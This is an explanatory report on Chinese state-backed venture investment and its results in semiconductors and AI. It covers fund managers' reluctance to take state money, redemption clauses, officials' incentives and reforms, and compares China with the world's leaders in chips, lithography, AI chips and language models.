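State investors differ from private ones in more than ownership. They tend to be richer, for example, and to favour certain regions and industries. To isolate the effect of government ties, Colonnelli and colleagues worked with Zero2IPO in late 2019 to create profiles of invented investors. A program randomly recombined components of real profiles, such as size, location, founding year and industry focus. About half of the invented profiles included a sentence tying the investor to central, provincial or local government.

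Zero2IPO invited 1,600 fund managers, and 688 took part. Each rated 20 investor profiles from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted to work with that investor. They were instructed to assume the investor was already interested, so that a low score would not simply mean the manager expected a refusal. To encourage truthful answers, Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce managers to real investors of the kind they preferred. Managers rated the importance of this service at about 7 out of 10.

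The table shows how some features of a profile changed its rating, which averaged 6.4.

| Feature of the invented investor | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Headquarters in Beijing | +0.21 |
| Registered capital of at least 1 billion yuan | +0.20 |
| Has put at least 1 billion yuan into such funds | +0.15 |
| Focus on a particular stage of investment | −0.09 |
| Government ties | −0.11 |
| Focus on particular industries | −0.23 |

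The economists estimate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid an investor with government ties. The figure is rough because they converted ratings into dollars using managers' preference for larger investors, and they acknowledge that the design sacrificed exact magnitudes for realism. The 0.11-point drop in ratings is small, since ratings typically varied by about 2 points.

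Real guidance funds usually also have a list of approved industries, and managers disliked an industry focus twice as much as government ties. But the funds tend to have more money, which managers liked. If these effects simply add up, a large state investor with a set industry and stage would score only about 0.09 points below a small private investor with neither, so its size would make up for most of what managers dislike about state investors.

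### Who disliked the state most

Privately owned managers rated investors 0.17 points lower if they had government ties, and the managers with the best past performance lowered their ratings the most. Managers that were partly or wholly state-owned did not rate these investors lower. The difference between private and state-owned managers is less certain after adjusting for how generously each manager scored in general.

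Central government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.33 points and provincial ties by 0.11, while local ties made no detectable difference. Colonnelli and colleagues explain the local result by the practical help that local governments can give young companies, such as permits and tax relief. The central government result depends on a single sentence in the profiles, so managers may have been reacting partly to its wording.

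In late 2021 the economists asked 361 of the same managers about the advantages and disadvantages of state investors. The managers most often named interference in investment decisions as the main disadvantage, and those who did had also shown the strongest dislike of state investors in the experiment. Few chose the state's demands about risk or time horizon. The published results show only each manager's top complaint, so they don't establish that such demands did not bother managers, as SCCEI's summary of the study, *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, concludes. The complaints can also overlap, since an official who vetoes a risky start-up is both interfering and avoiding risk.

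A parallel survey of 312 investors found that they strongly preferred managers who already had state investors, rating them 0.65 points higher. More than three-quarters of these investors were themselves partly or wholly state-owned, so the preference may mean that state investors feel safer following one another.

### Weaker returns at state-owned managers

Colonnelli and colleagues also compared managers' past returns. State-owned managers reported a median internal rate of return of about 23 percent a year, against 31 percent for private ones. The gap in average returns was 11 to 17 percentage points in their regressions, depending on whether they adjusted for size and location. Only about one in six managers supplied figures, and the returns probably include many paper gains. The study counts any manager with a government stake as state-owned, and the gap would probably be wider if it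 counted only those under state control.

State investors put their money with state-owned managers 1.6 times as often as chance would predict. The experiment suggests this may be because the best private managers turned the state down, rather than because of favouritism, as critics often claim. If private managers did turn the state down, training officials to choose better managers would achieve little unless the state also became a more attractive investor.

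### What a 2019 survey cannot show

Managers in 2019 could still compare the state with other sources of money, but those sources have since shrunk. Dollar funds, the usual vehicle for foreign investors, fell from nearly 14 percent of fundraising in 2021 to barely 1 percent by early 2025, according to Wang. A manager in Sichuan whose firm used to rely mostly on private investors told Caixin (2025) that 90 percent of its limited partners now represented state capital.

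A manager who would have given up $70 million to avoid state money in 2019 may now have no private offer. The experiment measured only preferences, so managers could now behave completely differently even if their preferences haven't changed. It also cannot show whether the best private managers now accept state money or have left the business. Those who accept it may be better than the managers the state could hire before, which would narrow the gap in returns. They may also face more interference because they can no longer go elsewhere.

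The sample itself leaned towards large, successful firms, which need the state's help least. Smaller managers may always have been more willing.

### How twenty years becomes five

Chinese guidance funds nominally have horizons of 15 to 20 years, but Wang estimates that by the time the money reaches a company, investors often want returns within three to five years. National officials set the long horizon, while the local officials and fund managers who deal with companies have shorter deadlines.

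Local officials change posts every three to five years and want measurable results before their next review. Many therefore impose reinvestment requirements, under which a fund or company must bring a set amount of investment to their area. Suppose three cities each put 200 million yuan into a one-billion-yuan fund, and each requires investment in its area worth 1.5 times its contribution. The manager must invest 900 million yuan in the three cities and has 100 million left for the best companies elsewhere.

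A company that is ready to build a factory can meet such a requirement within a year or two, while a research team with a prototype has little to relocate, so the requirement favours mature companies as well as local ones. The Diplomat's *China’s Impatient State Capital Impedes the Innovations It Aims to Promote* describes fund managers as, in effect, outside investment promotion offices for local governments. But according to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, Shenzhen's Futian district sets a ratio of only 50 percent and leaves investment decisions to managers, and a state-owned investor in Xiamen sets no ratio.

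Companies face a second deadline in the redemption clause, which lets an investor sell its stake back to the company or its founder if the company misses a target, usually a stock market listing by a certain date. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm that advised on about 250 venture and private equity deals in 2025, found that the average clause added simple interest of about 8 percent a year to the original investment. At that rate, an investor who put in 20 million yuan could demand about 28 million after five years. The investor keeps its shares and the gain if the company does well, but can demand repayment with interest, as a lender would, if it does badly.

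The usual deadline for a listing is three to five years after the investment, which may be too soon to judge a science start-up. CXMT, the state's most valuable success so far, listed ten years after its founding.

Estimates of how common the clauses are differ somewhat. Wang's figure of more than 80 percent of deals matches an estimate by the Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners, which Slashdot quotes from a news report. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a legal guide, puts the share above 90 percent. Han Kun found clauses in 80 percent of its 2025 deals, and in 87 percent of those in which investors bought shares in a company registered in mainland China. State investors are also most common in these mainland deals and take part in more than half of them. This overlap does not prove that state investors cause the clauses, because mainland law makes it harder for a company to buy back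 its own shares, which gives all investors a reason to make the founder liable.

Wang and Chambers both report that redemption clauses bind founders personally in about two-thirds of cases. The proportion was higher among Han Kun's clients, and the company alone was liable in only 10 percent of the firm's mainland deals with such a clause. Many founders negotiate a limit on their liability, such as the value of their shares, but others risk their family's assets. A founder who could lose a home in five years has good reason to choose a modest product that can be sold soon over a harder one that might fail.

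### Why one patient investor is not enough

Even a state fund willing to wait has reason to worry about the company's other investors. Each funding round usually has its own deadline, so the earliest investors can demand their money first and may use up the company's cash. Some investors therefore negotiate a right to claim repayment as soon as anyone else does, which means one impatient investor can trigger claims from the rest. Han Kun found this right in a third of the deals with redemption clauses.

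Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court added to the rush. According to Wang, it requires investors to use a buyback right within six months of the missed target. Before the guidance, an investor could tell a struggling founder that it would wait another two years. Now the investor may have to make a formal demand or lose the right.

Investors rarely used redemption clauses while companies could easily list on the stock market. One founder, whose childcare chain struggled during the pandemic, said her investors had promised never to enforce them, and she now owes them millions of dollars. As regulators tightened the listing process, exits through redemption nearly tripled to 641 in 2023 and rose another 68 percent in the first nine months of 2024, according to Reuters' *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights* (2024).

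Investors recover little from most of these claims. Caixin (2024), citing Lifeng Partners, reports that courts side with investors in more than 82 percent of disputes, but investors get all their money back in only 4.62 percent. A company that has failed to list usually has no cash, and its founder's shares are worth little.

State funds keep signing these clauses partly for reasons unrelated to repayment. A director of a state-owned investment group told Reuters that they are often agreed "merely for procedural compliance to avoid liability", because state funds face so many audits. An official who demanded a buyback clause and then sued can show that he tried to protect public money, even if he recovers none of it, while the founder bears the cost of the clause and the lawsuit.

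Redemption clauses have a legitimate use. A venture investor told Reuters that they guard against founders who switch to another business or waste the money, which an outside shareholder can do little to stop. Bold investors can use them too. According to KrASIA, when Hefei backed the display maker BOE in 2008, it required the company to buy back the city's shares once other investors had joined. The clause gave Hefei a way out after the riskiest years. A listing deadline, by contrast, exposes a company to redemption while it is still developing its product.

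### Why officials avoid early bets

Suppose an official can invest 10 million yuan in either a mature company or a start-up. The stake in the mature company will almost certainly be worth 11 million in a few years. The stake in the start-up has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 200 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average the start-up returns 20 million, nearly twice as much, but nine times out of ten the official will have to explain losing 10 million yuan of state assets.

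A private manager would accept those odds across a portfolio because a share of one large gain could make up for many failures. Officials rarely get such a share. The chairman of Jiangsu province's main venture investor said that his staff earned 300,000 to 400,000 yuan a year, while people doing the same work in the market earned 5 to 10 million. To address this, Jiangsu set up a separate firm in 2014, Addor Capital, in which the managers own up to 65 percent.

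The timing of assessments makes the problem worse. The Diplomat reports that officials who manage guidance funds are assessed every year on whether they have preserved or increased the value of state assets. A venture fund's failures usually come before its successes, so an official assessed in the early years looks incompetent and may have moved to another post before the gains arrive.

This seems to conflict with some officials' view that guidance fund losses bring little blame because the funds were carrying out policy, but both can be true. An official whose city joined fifty others in backing a priority industry can point to Beijing's plan, while one who backed an unknown company in an unfashionable field has to defend his own judgement. Fear of blame discourages unusual investments more than large ones, which may be why state funds can be both wasteful and cautious.

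### Rules that forgive losses

In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council addressed most of these problems in its guidance on government investment funds. It asked for longer assessment periods for venture funds. It also encouraged local governments to reduce or drop reinvestment requirements and to set up "fault tolerance" systems that excuse officials from liability for normal investment losses. Much of the document is encouragement rather than orders, but it does ban creating funds to lure companies. The guidance does not address redemption clauses. Investors and their industry bodies have since come under pressure to use these clauses in a "reasonable" way, according to Caixin's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026).

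Some local governments have gone further and stated how large a loss they will accept. In February 2025, Guangzhou's Huangpu district began allowing losses of up to 100 percent on a single seed or angel investment, the earliest kinds (Mok, 2025, *Guangzhou Development District (Huangpu District), Implementing Rules for Direct Equity Investment*). Anhui, the province around Hefei, announced in January 2026 that its angel funds of funds could lose up to 80 percent and that it would stop assessing them on individual funds or projects (GMT8 Press, 2026, *Anhui*).

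Huangpu's rule protects an official when a start-up investment fails, as seed investments normally do, but it doesn't specify how much the whole portfolio may lose. Anhui's rule covers losses across the portfolio, and a fund worth 55 percent of its cost in year 4 would be well within the limit.

The State Council's model excuses officials for losses only if they did their due diligence and followed the rules. That condition is reasonable, since a blanket exemption would also protect corrupt managers like those in the Big Fund scandal. But it gives officials another reason to collect proof of caution, and a redemption clause is one of the easiest forms of proof to get. Tolerating losses could therefore lead funds to invest in more start-ups but keep the terms that make founders avoid risk. The rules also don't change officials' pay, so officials still gain little from a very successful investment.

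### A fund with a twenty-year life

The national venture capital guidance fund is Beijing's main attempt to design a fund for long-term investment. It has a life of 20 years, with ten for investing and ten for selling, according to Zhitong Finance (2025). A sub-fund that starts in the first year could hold its shares for almost 20 years, but one that starts in the tenth would have only ten, no longer than an ordinary private fund.

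China's State Council described the 70 percent minimum for young companies as applying to the whole fund's capital, not only to its sub-funds. The fund also caps the average size of its sub-funds at 1 billion yuan, according to China Daily. The cap may matter as much as the percentage, because a manager with 10 billion yuan would struggle to invest it in companies that need 10 million each.

Wang reports that the three regional funds had signed more than 25 deals by mid-2026 in chips, quantum technology, biotechnology, AI and other fields. Nobody has published the companies' ages or the contract terms, so outsiders cannot yet check the 70 percent figure. Even if the ministry is patient, the companies may face the usual deadlines if the fund's co-investors include cities that require local factories and insurers that require redemption clauses. Caixin reported in 2024 that Shenzhen Capital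 Group, one of the regional managers, had sued many companies, mostly over buybacks.

Insurers can wait longer for returns than most investors because they collect premiums decades before they pay many of the claims. In July 2026 China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced a 5-billion-yuan fund for semiconductor companies and described it as patient capital (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds*). China Life is supplying 4.999 billion yuan of it (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*), so the fund has almost no outside investors and avoids the problem of conflicting deadlines.

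But the fund looks for companies with substantial know-how and a "well-established research and development system", which few start-ups have. An insurer must be able to pay its policyholders, so it makes sense for it to invest patiently but take little risk. Chip companies are also setting up their own funds. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) reports that CXMT, Alibaba, a Shanghai state investor and others set up a 3.91-billion-yuan fund for long-term research in June 2026, with CXMT's subsidiary holding 30 percent. A chipmaker can judge a new tool or material better than a city official, though it may favour firms that suit its own production lines.

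### Signs of change

Han Kun's contracts, the best recent data on behaviour, show the market moving towards younger companies and slightly gentler terms. The earliest rounds made up 16 percent of deals in 2017, 44 percent in 2024 and 41 percent in 2025. Redemption clauses fell to a nine-year low. Among the 2025 deals with a listing deadline, 41 percent allowed more than five years to list.

The reforms cannot explain most of this, because early-stage deals were becoming more common long before January 2025. The small fall in 2025 was fewer than ten deals, too few to be evidence against the reforms. Han Kun attributes the shift partly to caution, since the average deal was the smallest in nine years and investors bought smaller stakes. A fund that makes many small bets on young companies may risk less money than one that makes a few large bets on older ones. The firm also attributes the decline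 in redemption clauses partly to clients that invest in companies operating in the United States, where such clauses are rare. Its figures do not separate state investors from private ones, and its clients may be unusual.

State funds vary greatly. According to KrASIA, the sub-funds of Shenzhen's angel fund of funds had about 20 billion yuan and had invested in nearly 1,000 start-ups by April 2024, or at most about 20 million yuan each. Eight industry funds in Beijing made 167 investments worth 17 billion yuan, or about 100 million each, and nearly a fifth of the deals involved companies moving to the city. Only the Shenzhen fund looks like a venture investor in young companies. It dates from 2018, so a city could take early risks before the central government changed the rules.

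In January 2026, a year after the State Council's guidance, *新规破解科创投资痛点* (张, 2026), an analysis for a Chinese credit-rating agency, still listed a focus on short-term financial returns and a low tolerance for risk among the main problems of guidance funds nationwide. That month the NDRC and three other ministries issued the first national framework on where government funds should invest. *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026) describes it as an attempt to stop regions from duplicating one another's investments. The framework may reduce waste, but stricter central guidance could also make officials less willing to back a company outside the approved fields.

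## What the funded companies can make

In late 2026, China's gap with the world's best in the technologies Beijing had prioritized ranged from a few months in language models to ten years or more in the most advanced chipmaking machines. State money is only one possible reason for the progress. US export controls, foreign expertise, private companies and the memory shortage also helped.

### How to measure a chip industry

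A chip is a piece of silicon that can hold billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its calculations or control its memory. Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and name it after a length, such as 7 nanometres. At a smaller node, more transistors fit into the same area, and each one usually needs less power. The names no longer match any real dimension, so engineers compare nodes by the number of transistors per square millimetre.

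Other single measurements can mislead. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, examined a phone processor from SMIC's newest production line. The finest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart, about 10 percent closer than in Intel's latest processors, yet Intel's process fits considerably more transistors into the same area.

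Yield is the share of the chips on a silicon wafer that work. Defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. The research group Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, switched to smaller pieces of silicon. Its best AI chip of 2025 combined two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 2026 model combines two of about 400.

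If a process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the chance that a piece has no defect is e^(−0.2 × area), or 26 percent for the larger piece and 45 percent for the smaller. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 106 larger pieces or 177 smaller ones, ignoring waste at the edges. It would therefore produce about 28 good large pieces, enough for 14 of the older chips, or 79 good small ones, enough for 39 of the newer chips.

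World market share shows whether customers buy a company's products, but a company can win a large share with older technology. Self-sufficiency is the share of a country's chip demand that its own suppliers meet. The domestic equipment share is the proportion of machinery in a country's chip plants made by its own toolmakers. A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a plant full of imported machines adds to self-sufficiency but will struggle to expand if the foreign toolmakers stop selling.

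### Logic chips

Logic chips do the calculations in phones, computers and AI systems. SMIC's most advanced process for making them, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is slightly more than the 108 million of N6, an older process from the Taiwanese market leader TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. The TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next AI chips fits about 224 million.

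TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) concluded from a Huawei phone processor that SMIC's N+3 process is well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process in 2020, before export controls ended the relationship late that year. Its 2025 phone processor was therefore made on a less advanced process than its 2020 one, which puts SMIC at least five years behind TSMC.

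SemiAnalysis found that Huawei's 2025 processor performs about as well as those in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Huawei is further behind in energy efficiency. The fast cores in Apple's 2020 laptop chip do 57 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core at about the same power.

SMIC's main obstacle is lithography, the step that prints a chip's pattern onto the wafer with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine lines in a single pass. US-led export controls bar ASML from selling these machines to China (Li 2026, *Where has China's push for chip self-reliance taken it?*). SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes the finest layers several times, which raises costs and the risk of errors. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre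 process before the end of the decade, and TSMC's chips to remain about twice as dense.

SMIC does much better with older processes, which suit cars, appliances and power supplies. In the second quarter of 2026 it ran at 93.7 percent of capacity and raised its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) accepts that Chinese contract chipmakers can fill their plants and earn money this way, but still sees a gap in lithography, high-end measuring machines and leading-edge production.

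### Memory chips

CXMT had 7.67 percent of the world DRAM market in the last quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua, citing the consultancy Omdia. Its share of revenue has since reached about 9 percent. In late 2025 CXMT was making phone memory with a process roughly equal to its rivals' 1z generation. Samsung has shipped the next generation, 1a, in volume since 2022, so CXMT's products were at least three years behind.

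CXMT is also behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips so that an AI chip can read data faster. It planned to start mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of 2026, when SK Hynix had already moved on to HBM4. HBM4 is two generations ahead of HBM3 because there was another version between them.

YMTC has come closer to the leaders in flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, and now ranks third in the world by shipments. Flash makers increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so they can make progress without EUV machines. YMTC's market share doesn't show how many years it is behind the leaders, but it suggests that the company's products are good enough for many customers.

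### Chipmaking equipment

Chinese toolmakers supplied about 35 percent of the equipment installed at chip plants in China in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). The figure comes from China's semiconductor industry association, which has an interest in reporting progress. The broker China Securities estimated the share at 4.9 percent in 2018 and 19.9 percent in 2023. The two sources may use different methods, but both show the share rising.

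The domestic share varies widely by type of machine. It has passed 40 percent in etching, which removes material from the wafer, and in thin-film deposition, which adds it (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). China has no commercial product in advanced lithography. A team of former ASML engineers has built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, using some parts from older ASML machines, according to a Reuters investigation that Li cites. The government wants the machine to produce working chips by 2028.

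Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. TSMC was using EUV machines in production by 2020, when Huawei was the only customer for its first EUV process. The gap is therefore likely to be ten years or more.

### AI chips and computing power

Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia and expects it to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips. Its current system links 384 chips and Nvidia's links 72, but moving data between so many chips takes time and power.

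Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before export controls took effect or have smuggled since. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese firms can make, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

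Writers disagree about what limits production most. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that it is SMIC's capacity, for which 15 designers are competing. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. Memory would then be the tighter limit for Huawei, but smaller designers without Huawei's influence over SMIC may still be short of wafers.

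Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. It has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It had estimated Colossus 2's power at 946 megawatts in September, which gives Horinger about 18 percent as much power. China can supply the electricity, but its chips do less computing per megawatt.

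Horinger runs on Huawei's 910B and 910C chips. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so even this site uses some foreign-made parts.

One site may be unrepresentative, because China could spread its computing across many smaller ones. But a dataset that Epoch AI published in March 2025 also shows a wide gap, with about 850,000 H100 equivalents in the United States and about 110,000 in China, according to the compilation *US vs China*. The dataset is now old and covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's large computing clusters.

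### Language models

Chinese language models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. By December 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were Chinese. They were some months behind the strongest public American models, and the leading American laboratories had even stronger unreleased models.

According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in *US vs China*, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one common measure was 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. A gap in points can't be converted directly into months, and it narrows on any test that the best models have nearly mastered, but a fall this large is hard to explain by that narrowing alone.

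Most of this progress relied on American hardware. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes the problem partly to Chinese chips' software, which has many bugs and poor documentation. Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips, but still prefer Nvidia's when they can get them.

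Chinese companies now report training and running large AI models on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim, among others. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Running a finished model is easier than training one because it needs less communication between chips.

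### The 70 percent target

The best-known official target is 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* describes it as the Big Fund's aim, with a goal of 40 percent for 2020, while Li attributes it to the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. The detailed chip plan, the State Strategic Advisory Committee's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015), instead projected that Chinese output would meet 49 percent of domestic demand in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030, which implies about 62 percent in 2025 if progress is steady.

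China publishes no official self-sufficiency rate, and outside estimates vary with what they count.

| Measure | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese-owned firms, as a share of China's market | 2020 | 5.9% |
| Chips made in China, foreign-owned plants included | 2020 | 15.9% |
| Chips made in China, foreign-owned plants included (forecast) | 2025 | 18% |
| Demand met by domestic suppliers, by value (Goldman Sachs) | 2024 | 14% |
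| Share supplied by Chinese companies (Nikkei) | 2024 | 33% |

The 2020 figures come from the research firm IC Insights, as reported in EMSNow's *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025"*. The 2025 figure is calculated from TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), which forecast that plants in China would make chips worth $33.6 billion for a market of $183 billion. Nikkei's estimate appears in a news summary by the market research firm TrendForce (2026).

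Estimates of China's chip self-sufficiency can differ depending on whether they count a chip that a Shenzhen company designs and a Taiwanese plant makes. The official roadmap probably used a broad definition, since it gave a figure of 41 percent for 2015, while IC Insights gave only 15.9 percent for plants in China in 2020. The roadmap also set output goals for design and packaging firms, so it may have added their sales to those of the chip plants.

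China missed the 70 percent target on every outside estimate, and even Nikkei's figure of 33 percent is less than half of it. China did better against the roadmap's technical goals, which called for mass production at 16 or 14 nanometres by 2020. SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre-class chips by 2022, though it made them with imported machines.

Counting chips by number rather than value makes the progress look larger, because a simple power controller counts the same as an AI processor. Chinese output rose from 109 billion chips in 2015 to 484 billion in 2025 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*).

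Thirteen industry executives have now proposed 80 percent self-sufficiency by 2030, while Goldman Sachs expects about 37 percent. The executives also want 7-nanometre production lines that use only Chinese equipment, but China cannot yet build such lines.

### Export controls as a rival explanation

Until late 2020, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers. If the United States had not cut Huawei off from TSMC, it would probably have stayed, and SMIC would have lacked its most demanding Chinese customer. Huawei returned to designing its own phone processors in 2023, this time with SMIC manufacturing them. By the third quarter of 2026, Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*).

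The same export controls may have brought SMIC better customers, but they also deny it the EUV machines it needs to make more advanced chips, so their net effect on its technology is uncertain.

Export controls also raise China's self-sufficiency rate by cutting imports. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 foreign AI chips and 50 domestic ones, so domestic suppliers have a third of the market. If controls cut the foreign chips to 40 and domestic production rises to 60, the domestic share rises to 60 percent, even though the country gets a third fewer chips. Goldman Sachs expects domestic products to pass 50 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026). That rise will come partly from better Chinese chips and partly from the loss of American ones.

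The share could fall again if Washington relaxed its rules. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues against doing so. It estimates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

Beijing also pushes the country's AI companies to buy domestic chips, according to market sources cited by Liu (2026) in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*. It reportedly approves new chip plants only if at least half of their equipment is Chinese. These buying rules would help toolmakers even if no state fund owned shares in them.

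The timing of Chinese toolmakers' gains suggests that demand mattered a great deal. Four years after the Big Fund began, Chinese tools still had less than 5 percent of the market. A chip plant that installs a poor machine can lose far more in ruined wafers than it saves on the price, so managers had little reason to try an unproven Chinese supplier while they could buy the best foreign machines. The Chinese share rose sevenfold over the next seven years, as imports became harder to get.

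The earlier investment may still have helped. Machines take years to develop, and plants could switch to Chinese etching tools only because Chinese toolmakers already had some to sell. The Big Fund had held shares in Naura, one of the largest of these toolmakers, for nearly a decade. Its money may have kept suppliers going until export controls brought them customers. If so, neither the investment nor the controls would have achieved as much alone.

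### Foreign expertise, private firms and prices

Chinese companies have also bought, hired or attracted much of their knowledge from abroad. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that China cut its dependence on imports largely by using foreign firms. Beijing pressed some to produce locally in return for market access, and Chinese firms bought others for their technology. Rhodium counts memory chips among the successes. A Korean company's plant in China reduces imports but does not directly improve any Chinese company's technology.

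Expertise doesn't guarantee success. Sheng Jinghao, a former engineer at the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Seimitsu, founded the chip company Jian Wen Lu in 2016. The company was once considered promising in chips for 5G phones but has since collapsed.

Private companies did much of the work for which state funds might otherwise take credit. Huawei designs both the most advanced phone processor and the leading AI chip that SMIC makes, and it is building its own chip plants. When SMIC improves its process by working with Huawei's engineers, both SMIC's state shareholders and Huawei can claim some of the credit.

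The memory shortage also inflates any figure measured in money. In the first two months of 2026, the value of China's chip exports rose 72.6 percent, but the number of chips exported rose only 13 percent, while prices rose 52 percent. Du's article for the state news service Xinhua Finance, *128 Semiconductor Companies on STAR Market Post Combined Revenue*, presents this as proof that the industry has shed its low-end image. But memory prices were rising for every producer in the world in those months, so the higher prices don't necessarily reflect better products. The customs figures also include exports from foreign-owned plants.

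### Comparing segments

If state equity were the main cause of progress, the segments that received most of it should have advanced furthest. The table compares them.

| Segment | Position against the world's best | State equity |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM | At least three years behind | Very large, from Hefei, Anhui and the Big Fund |
| Flash memory | Third in world shipments | Big Fund phases I and II own 12 and 11 percent of YMTC |
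| Logic chips | At least five years behind | Large, with the Big Fund now SMIC's third-largest shareholder |
| EUV lithography | Ten years or more behind | A priority since 2015, but the amount is not public |
| AI chips | About four years behind | Phase III stakes in young designers, while the leader, Huawei, is private |
| Language models | Some months behind | Little before 2025 |

The YMTC stakes come from TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026).

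Chinese companies advanced furthest in language models, the field with the least state equity. Before 2025, the strongest Chinese models came mainly from private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which was financed by a hedge fund. State funds had by then invested in thousands of AI firms, but most of these made other kinds of software. Lithography was still the weakest segment after a decade as an official priority.

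This comparison is suggestive, but the segments differ in more than funding. Researchers publish many of the methods behind language models, and until export controls tightened, a Chinese company could buy the same Nvidia chips as its American rivals. A team could go from first experiments to a competitive model within a few years. An EUV machine depends on thousands of specialised parts, many of which only one supplier can make, and on skills that ASML's engineers built up over decades. More money cannot quickly reproduce either. Chinese lithography might have been even further behind without state support.

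The Big Fund also has not concentrated its equity spending on lithography, so its record is not yet evidence of what a decade of such spending could achieve. Its first two phases gave priority to chip plants, and phase II's largest single investment was $1.5 billion for SMIC. In mid-2025 the plan for phase III was to focus on lithography and design software, but by November 2026 DIGITIMES was reporting a shift towards large-scale manufacturing and the purchase of equipment companies.

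Rhodium found that Chinese firms gained most in industries that needed a great deal of capital, had a large home market (often with state support), or were too new to have an established leader. Memory fits the first description and language models fit the last. Lithography also needs a great deal of capital, but it has few customers and a single leader with a long head start.

By this reasoning, state equity should make the most difference where companies lack large, long-term investment rather than knowledge. DRAM is the clearest example, because private investors had turned CXMT down. Other firms' technology and a protected home market probably helped CXMT, but neither would have paid for its plants.

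## What state investors in other countries achieved

State investors outside China helped create the world's leading contract chipmaker, but they also lost large sums on companies that never caught up. Because these cases differ in who else invested, where the technology came from and how long the state stayed invested, they provide a rough check on whether China's mixed results come from state ownership itself or from how China practises it.

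### Taiwan and the founding of TSMC

Taiwan's government development fund supplied 48.3 percent of the capital when Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) opened in 1987. The Dutch electronics company Philips took about 27.5 percent, and Taiwanese businesses took the rest. The company started with a little over $200 million, so the government's share cost roughly $100 million.

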